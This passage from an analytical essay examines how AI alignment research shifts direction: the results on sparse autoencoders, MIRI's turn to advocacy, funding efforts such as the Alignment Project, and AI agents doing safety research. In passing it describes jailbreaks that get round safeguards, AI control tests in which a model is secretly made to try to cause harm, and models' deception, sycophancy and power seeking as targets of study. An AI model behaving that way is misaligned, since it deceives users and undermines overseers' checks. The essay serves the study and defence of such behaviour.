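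The task was to detect harmful requests, including ones that used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The researchers trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. For comparison they used a linear probe, which is much like Rosenblatt's perceptron but takes its inputs from the model's internal activity. They had expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to pick up fewer coincidences in the training data, and so to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

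Instead, the linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector with a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One with about 20 features handled familiar jailbreaks well but did clearly worse on new ones, and further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues announced that the team would give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment".

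Kantamneni and Engels (2025) reached a similar result at MIT. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, they tested detectors in conditions where they thought sparse autoencoders should help, such as when there were few examples, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. The autoencoders sometimes won on a particular dataset, but with enough datasets some wins will happen by luck. A fairer test is whether researchers who already have the simple methods get better results by adding autoencoders, and they did not do so consistently.

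In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers describe how promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a good simple method. They found this discouraging because they had wanted sparse autoencoders to outperform simpler methods. This is the sort of plain reporting that Lakatos asked for. But the two sets of results are not fully independent, since members of the Google DeepMind team coauthored the MIT paper.

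*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests one reason for the failures. It used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Researchers had often judged new designs by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity, so they could keep improving on that measure without getting much closer to the real features.

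### Who changed course?

One team had invested more in the method than almost anyone, yet moved away from it within months of its own bad result. The rest of the field didn't clearly follow. The estimated staff for this work was 10 to 50 in the 2024 list and 50 to 100 in the 2025 list, so taken literally, the number didn't fall. The 2025 entry has 44 papers and posts, more than any other entry except red-teaming.

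That looks like persistence after poor results, but there are other explanations. Many of the 44 are criticisms of sparse autoencoders or attempts to repair them, and researchers had probably begun others before March. The 2025 list also covers only the first eight months after Google DeepMind's announcement, which is too little time for a student halfway through a project to change topics.

Researchers also had a scientific reason to continue working on sparse autoencoders. The detection tests involved things that people could already label, such as harmful requests. A linear probe needs those labels, whereas a sparse autoencoder may find something nobody had thought to look for. In 2025 OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features that drive emergent misalignment in a model. Kantamneni and Engels say they can't rule out that the method is useful for other tasks. Google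 DeepMind released a second Gemma Scope in December 2025.

By then its team had drawn a broader conclusion, which Neel Nanda and others published in late 2025 as "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability". *Pragmatic interpretability* became a new entry in the 2025 list. Researchers who take this approach start from a concrete safety problem, such as finding a model's hidden goals, instead of trying to work out everything a model computes. They use simple tools where they can and check their progress on tasks with measurable results. Arb Research estimated that 30 to 60 people worked on this, compared with 100 to 200 on the older project of reverse-engineering models.

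Anthropic, which did much to popularize sparse autoencoders, kept more of the older ambition. In March 2025, the same month as Google DeepMind's announcement, it published detailed maps of the steps inside a language model, made with a method closely related to sparse autoencoders.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since acknowledged weaknesses in a different method, alignment training. In its "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape the character of Claude, the company's AI, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic sells models trained this way, so it had some reason not to say so. But the statement is about training and doesn't settle whether sparse autoencoders are worth pursuing. It is also too recent to tell whether it will change anyone's work.

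### Why MIRI gave up technical research

MIRI's shift from agent foundations to advocacy is harder to connect to a result, because this kind of theory seldom produces anything that counts as a failure. The 2024 list classes MIRI's agent foundations work as inactive and calls MIRI a policy organisation, but doesn't explain the change.

At the end of 2020, MIRI announced that a research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. This is a fairly clear case of an organisation dropping an approach because it was going badly, although MIRI had kept most of the work secret, so outsiders couldn't judge it. Agent foundations, a separate line of work, continued for more than three years.

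In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would take priority over research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before AI became catastrophically dangerous, and it wanted governments to stop development of the most advanced AI. The agent foundations team left later that year.

Urgency therefore seems to be the main reason. A theory that needs thirty years may be sound and still be the wrong thing to work on if one expects a disaster in ten. Lack of money is a less likely reason, since MIRI had received about $20 million in cryptocurrency donations in 2021. Results probably mattered indirectly, because faster progress on the theory would have given MIRI more hope of finishing in time.

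The research itself continued. The 2025 list has an active entry for agent foundations with ten papers and posts, and the people it names include Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, who had both worked at MIRI. Demski wrote that he and his colleagues had drifted apart intellectually for a decade but that their ideas had begun to converge in 2025. That could be a sign of real progress, but it could also happen in any small group whose members talk to each other a lot, and the theorists have no agreed test for telling which it is.

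### New methods or a new paradigm?

One can read the move away from sparse autoencoders as part of what Kuhn called normal science, since it replaced a disappointing method within the same paradigm. Google DeepMind's researchers now favour linear probes, which are older and simpler than autoencoders, but they still study the internal activity of trained language models and hope that this will make AI safer.

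The other reading is that the team changed its standard for a good result, which Kuhn considered part of a paradigm change. By the older standard, an accurate account of how a model works was an achievement even if nobody could use it yet. A pragmatic researcher would want to know whether the account helps with a task, and whether something simpler would help as much.

The first reading fits better, because people can move between the two styles without retraining and many do both. If it is right, the reversal is good evidence that alignment researchers can give up a tool but weak evidence that they could give up their shared assumptions, because nobody had to question whether experiments on current models will tell us much about far more capable ones.

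Responding to evidence can even narrow a field. Interpretability used to have a distinctive goal, which was to fully understand what a model computes. If its researchers increasingly choose projects by measurable benefit on current models, their work will look more like the rest of empirical alignment. Critics such as Wentworth could call this streetlighting. Nanda's side could answer that researchers without such measurements had spent years improving a tool that lost to a much simpler one.

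MIRI's change fits neither reading. It stopped trying to solve the technical problem but kept its theory of why AI is dangerous. By Kuhn's standard MIRI more or less left science, since it took up no rival approach, but it left because it believed its theory.

### Few agendas say what would end them

Entries in the 2024 and 2025 lists usually include a "theory of change", an account of how the research could make AI safer. Hardly any describe a result that would persuade the researchers to stop. Without that description, a researcher can always decide after a bad result that the experiment tested the wrong task.

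The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, comes closest. It aims to predict how a neural network will behave by analysing its structure. It has set a definite standard for these predictions, which must be provably at least as accurate as estimates from sampling (running the network many times and counting what happens).

Sampling does badly on rare events, so this is a useful target. If a model does something disastrous once in a million runs, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 runs will miss it. But ARC's standard defines success without setting a point at which failure should end the work. Arb Research also calls it the "current" goalpost, which suggests that it may move. The 2024 list includes Dávid Matolcsi among the people on this agenda, and the 2025 list includes his critique, "Obstacles in ARC's research agenda". Ngo, by contrast, promised to reconsider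 his plans at the end of the year but set no standard for judging them.

Weak-to-strong generalisation also includes a test of its own techniques. Its researchers use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. They plan to track whether their techniques fail as models improve, and to measure where they fail. The estimated number of staff working on this agenda fell from 10–50 in 2024 to 2–20 in 2025. The drop may have little to do with results, since OpenAI had disbanded the team that started the agenda.

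AI control researchers test safeguards by secretly substituting a model that is trying to cause harm and seeing whether the safeguards catch it before a simulated catastrophe. A set of safeguards can clearly fail this test, but the agenda as a whole can't, because researchers can always design better safeguards.

A stopping condition for something like sparse autoencoders wouldn't be hard to write. Suppose a team chose 20 practical tasks in advance and agreed to cut the work back unless the autoencoders beat the best simple method on at least 15. If the two were equally good, so that each task was a coin toss, the autoencoders would fail the test about 98% of the time. If they were good enough to win 80% of such tasks, they would fail about 20% of the time. In Akerlof and Michaillat's terms, these are the rates at which the test would reject a useless method and a useful one, and they are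 far better than the 60% and 50% in the tenure example.

Real tasks overlap, so the true figures would be somewhat worse. The team would also have to choose tasks that suit the method's purpose. Discovering unknown problems is harder to score than detecting known ones, but one could hide a flaw in a model and see which team finds it first. Agent foundations has no obvious equivalent, because there is no known correct definition of an agent to check proposals against. Its researchers could still say what they expect to prove within five years, and what they would do if they hadn't proved it.

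## What has been tried to widen alignment research, and is it likely to work?

Dropping a failed method doesn't bring new ideas into a field. In the past few years, a government institute, a consultancy and a group of mathematicians have tried to bring some into alignment research by funding outsiders, backing neglected ideas and giving theorists a place to meet. Most of these efforts are too recent to have produced much, so the best evidence about whether they will work often comes from the closest cases in other sciences.

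### The Alignment Project

The largest effort is the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says alignment needs expertise from researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's abilities, and shortlisted 101. It helped those applicants improve their plans, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty won grants, which is about one in 13 of all applicants and 59% of those shortlisted. The first stage, for which the original timetable allowed one week, therefore eliminated most applicants.

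The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000. One went to a group that includes the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour and will apply their methods to AI systems. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who want to make the outcome of training easier to predict. The grantees also include insiders. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, received a grant to develop an AI system that judges hypotheses without pursuing goals of its own.

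If Myers's estimates for biomedicine apply here, £450,000 is too little to make an established scientist change direction much. But Bergemann and Morris can go on doing economics, so they don't need to. They resemble the refugee chemists, who brought knowledge that American inventors lacked, kept using it and took few people's jobs. By that comparison, the Alignment Project will do best with people who can apply what they already know.

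The Project widens the field's range of methods more than its range of problems. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists two challenges that proposals may address: how to prevent AI systems from doing things that endanger collective security, even if they may try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Both are broad, but the institute chose them before any outsider applied, so a philosopher who wanted to argue that both are badly posed would have had trouble getting a grant.

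It is also unclear how long the money will last. When the UK government announced the grants in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* in February 2026, it promised a second round that summer. UK AISI later said on the website for *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A single round may bring people into the field without keeping them there. The Hughes investigators' output pulled ahead only after four or five years, and neural network research survived on modest support that lasted for decades.

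OpenAI gave the Project $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company wants to pay for research that would still be useful if today's favoured methods stopped working on more advanced models. It says its money doesn't influence the selection. A company that works mainly on one approach is paying other people to try different ones, which is close to the division of labour Kitcher wanted.

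Nobody can yet say what the 60 projects have achieved. The 41 shortlisted applicants who were not funded would make a useful comparison group, since they resemble the winners much more than the other 700 applicants do. If they did the alignment research they had proposed with other funding, the grants changed less than the list of projects suggests.

### Neglected approaches

AE Studio, an American software consultancy with a background in neuroscience and brain–computer interfaces, looks for promising alignment ideas that few people are working on. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* puts the programme at about 15 full-time staff. They build and test prototypes of ideas from theorists who could use engineering help. One project trains a model to represent itself and others in similar ways, hoping to make it deceive people less.

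The programme gives priority to methods with a "negative alignment tax", which make a model more capable as well as safer. Companies would be glad to use such methods, so they are fairly likely to find them without help. Outside support is probably most needed for ideas that make a model safer but somewhat less capable.

AE Studio's case for neglected approaches rests partly on a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, reported by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Respondents did not think the field was on track to solve alignment, and the company concludes in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* that researchers should pursue additional approaches. This doesn't quite follow, because someone may think the field is off track because it has too little time or money for its existing approaches. AE Studio also has an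 interest in this conclusion, since it promotes itself as the place to work on neglected approaches.

Survey respondents also accurately predicted how promising their colleagues would find different lines of research. This is evidence against one possible cause of lock-in, where everyone privately doubts the popular approach but believes that everyone else supports it. The result doesn't show that the shared opinions are right.

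Many of the neglected ideas that AE Studio picks will probably be as wrong as the expanding earth hypothesis. That isn't a reason to avoid trying them, as long as the failed attempts cost little and the company reports them.

### Theory conferences and fellowships

ILIAD is a yearly conference on the mathematics of alignment. The first, in Berkeley in 2024, was planned for more than 100 people, about eight times the number McAleese counted in full-time theory jobs a year later. The comparison is loose because ILIAD covers more than agent foundations. *Announcing ILIAD* also lists singular learning theory, which applies geometry to how neural networks learn, and computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that came from physics. Still, the gap suggests that more people are interested in theory than have full-time jobs in it.

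Participants apply to attend ILIAD, then propose and lead many of the sessions themselves. That makes it easier for someone with an odd idea to get a hearing, since no committee has to approve it first. Tickets were free in the first two years. The organisers hope this format will release people's "latent creative energies" (*Announcing ILIAD 2026*), but they have not measured whether it does.

The closest precedent is CIFAR's programme on neural networks, which brought the same scattered believers together year after year. ILIAD seems to do this too. *Announcing ILIAD2* (2025) names six attendees, five of whom were on the 2024 speaker list. But CIFAR's researchers also had university posts and, eventually, ImageNet results that showed they were right, neither of which a conference can supply.

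Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued at the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* that many theoretical proposals remain disconnected from experimental work. At the same event, Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, argued that the field already has workable tools but largely fails to use them. If Gleave is right, careful engineering with existing tools would do more good than another theory.

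Some fellowships also recruit people trained in other subjects. PIBBSS, which began in 2022, pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience and the social sciences with alignment mentors for a summer. The organisation behind ILIAD runs a course in applied mathematics for alignment, and planned three more fellowship cohorts for 2026. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helps run it, justifies this by arguing that timelines are short, so the sooner people join the better.

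Fellows from other subjects have two sets of ideas to connect, like the successful life scientists Liénard and colleagues studied, but they are rushed and have little time to connect them.

### Would several large funders be better than one?

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving. Jack Lewars argued in 2026 that two funders of its size would be better than one twice as large. He expects that people made rich by AI companies could give away $37 billion or more, and he wants them to use the money to build up other large funders instead of giving it all to the existing ones.

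His main reason is that grantees depend on the judgement of one organisation, sometimes of one programme officer. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" That question could affect their plans even if nobody rejected their ideas. Lewars adds that a single funder is a single point of failure, as FTX's collapse showed on a smaller scale. He also says that staff who handle $100 million grants are seldom the right people to judge a $100,000 grant.

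Lewars advises large donors professionally and manages a fund of his own, so he would gain if they took his advice. He acknowledges this and also sets out the objections. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so new funders may hire them from the old ones and end up with the same opinions. And when several funders can each act alone, a harmful project needs approval from only the most optimistic of them.

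These two objections partly cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder has a 20% chance of backing an unusual good project and a 3% chance of backing a harmful one. With five funders who judge independently, the chance that at least one backs the project rises to 67% for the good one and 14% for the harmful one. If all five hire from the same pool and think alike, the chances stay near 20% and 3%. So new funders who think like the old one would add little danger, but also few new ideas. Lewars's answer to the danger is a handful of professional funders who compare notes, which seems reasonable as long as they don't also copy each other's decisions.

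It is easier to recruit many donors than to get independent judgements about what to fund. Sixteen organisations back the Alignment Project, but one selection process decided who got the money. The new philanthropists may also be less independent than they look. If most of their wealth is in the shares of two or three AI companies, a crash could hit them all at once.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

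AI systems may soon do more to change the range of alignment research than any funder. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned teams of five AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (here, giving up a true answer because the user disagrees).

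Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw its score on several benchmarks and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. On all ten problems, the top method also improved behaviour on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas on seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so anyone with a benchmark now has a cheap way to improve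 results on it.

The agents tended to converge on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a well-known 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used the same family of techniques. For jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched methods when another one worked better, so in at least these two cases the convergence looks more like a justified choice than lock-in.

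Chen and colleagues also made the agents more original by rejecting any proposal that an AI judge found too familiar. On sycophancy, this raised the winning method's novelty score from 39 to 64 out of 100, compared with 36 for the human ideas, and the benchmark scores held up. In a separate audit, where another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversation, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Nobody can raise a human field's originality this way, so AI agents could in principle explore more widely than human researchers do.

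However, Chen and colleagues point out that the agents have nothing to improve on without a benchmark, and that some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare to have one. The agents would therefore greatly speed up work on problems that are already easy to test, the ones under Wentworth's streetlight, without extending research to the rest.

The agents might free researchers to work on problems that nobody knows how to measure. In a further experiment, a single agent spent 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. If agents did this work routinely, hundreds of people in post-training could do something else. But researchers still get jobs and grants for visible results, and the agents have just made those much easier to produce on measurable problems. Hao and colleagues found that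 scientists covered a slightly narrower range of topics when they used AI, and alignment researchers probably will too unless there is a deliberate effort to prevent it.

### Can anyone tell which proposals are good?

Choosing a research direction is harder to test than improving a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts eight AI research problems and measured how much computing they needed to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Because the problems were fixed in advance and each had a score, the test shows that the model was good at designing experiments but doesn't measure whether it would have picked a problem worth solving.

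*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is an attempt to measure judgement about what to work on. An AI model wrote 135 proposals for safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them. Each researcher scored proposals alone, then discussed them with a partner and revised the scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher clearly preferred one. Other researchers' scores matched that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

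Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so these results don't rank the models reliably. Still, none of the models looks ready to run a grants programme.

Fable 5's mistakes were systematic. It agreed with the experts on 69% of the pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. The models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question they had been shown. A judge that does this would be especially bad at recognising a proposal whose main merit is that it rejects the question.

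The human results are more troubling for grantmakers. The 77% figure applies only to the clearest preferences. Across all first judgements of proposals on the same question, Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion didn't help overall, and agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement was higher, at 68%, only for the judgements that a researcher still felt strongly confident about after discussion, and fewer than one in five met that condition.

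Low agreement doesn't make reviewers useless. Suppose that one of two proposals really is better and that each reviewer picks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two reviewers then agree with probability:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If two reviewers agree 68% of the time, *p*, the chance that each picks the better proposal, is 0.8, because both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. If they agree 53% of the time, *p* is about 0.62, and a majority vote of five such reviewers would pick the better proposal about 72% of the time. But 53% is close enough to 50% that the reviewers may have been guessing. And if they all learned the same assumptions, they will make the same mistakes, so adding more reviewers won't help, and high agreement will be weak evidence that they are right.

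These researchers worked under poor conditions. A commenter in an online discussion of *TASTE* calculates that they spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. In the same discussion, one of the benchmark's creators accepts that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked, since the models couldn't discuss anything. Real applications also vary more than proposals written on request by one AI model, and UK AISI's reviewers could no doubt agree on the worst of the 800 applications.

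But a different panel might well have picked many different projects from among the reasonable ones. The same is true of AE Studio's choice of neglected ideas and any new funder's choice of grantees. Reviewers who can't tell which idea is best are likely to rely on things they can judge, such as the applicant's record or how clearly she describes her plan, and both favour familiar work. A scheme that tries to widen the field by selecting the best ideas could therefore end up funding more of the work the field already does.

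### Where older sciences are a poor guide

Most of the evidence about widening a field comes from sciences that were older and larger than alignment research, and under less time pressure. Some of these differences make the efforts described here look more promising. Few alignment researchers have had time to become as dominant as the star scientists whose deaths Azoulay and colleagues studied, so newcomers may meet less resistance. The field is also small enough for one fund to support a sizeable share of its researchers, which would be impossible in biomedicine. If each of the Alignment Project's 60 grants supports two full-time people, which is a guess, the total is 120 people, a fifth as many as McAleese counted in all of technical AI safety.

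The main obstacle to these efforts is time. The refugee chemists' effect on American patents peaked about 20 years after they arrived, and CIFAR's programme had run for eight years before AlexNet. Anyone who expects very powerful AI within a few years can't wait that long. AI agents may shorten the delay for quick experiments on small models. It is less clear that they will speed up the development of a new theory, or shorten the years a physicist needs to learn which alignment problems are worth working on.

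The companies' role has no good parallel in the older cases. OpenAI and Anthropic help pay for the Alignment Project, employ many of the field's researchers and decide who may study their most advanced models. Drug companies also pay for research on their own products, but they don't use those products to do the research. If AI agents take over more of alignment research, the AI companies will also supply the researchers, which will be the same systems whose safety is in doubt.

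Money from the companies can still pay for good work, and OpenAI says it doesn't control the process its grant went through. This funding would face a harder test if a grantee concluded that a company should stop what it was doing. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomes independent groups such as Sequent partly because they could raise the alarm about companies like his, and Sequent's founders have warned that they "might need to yell".
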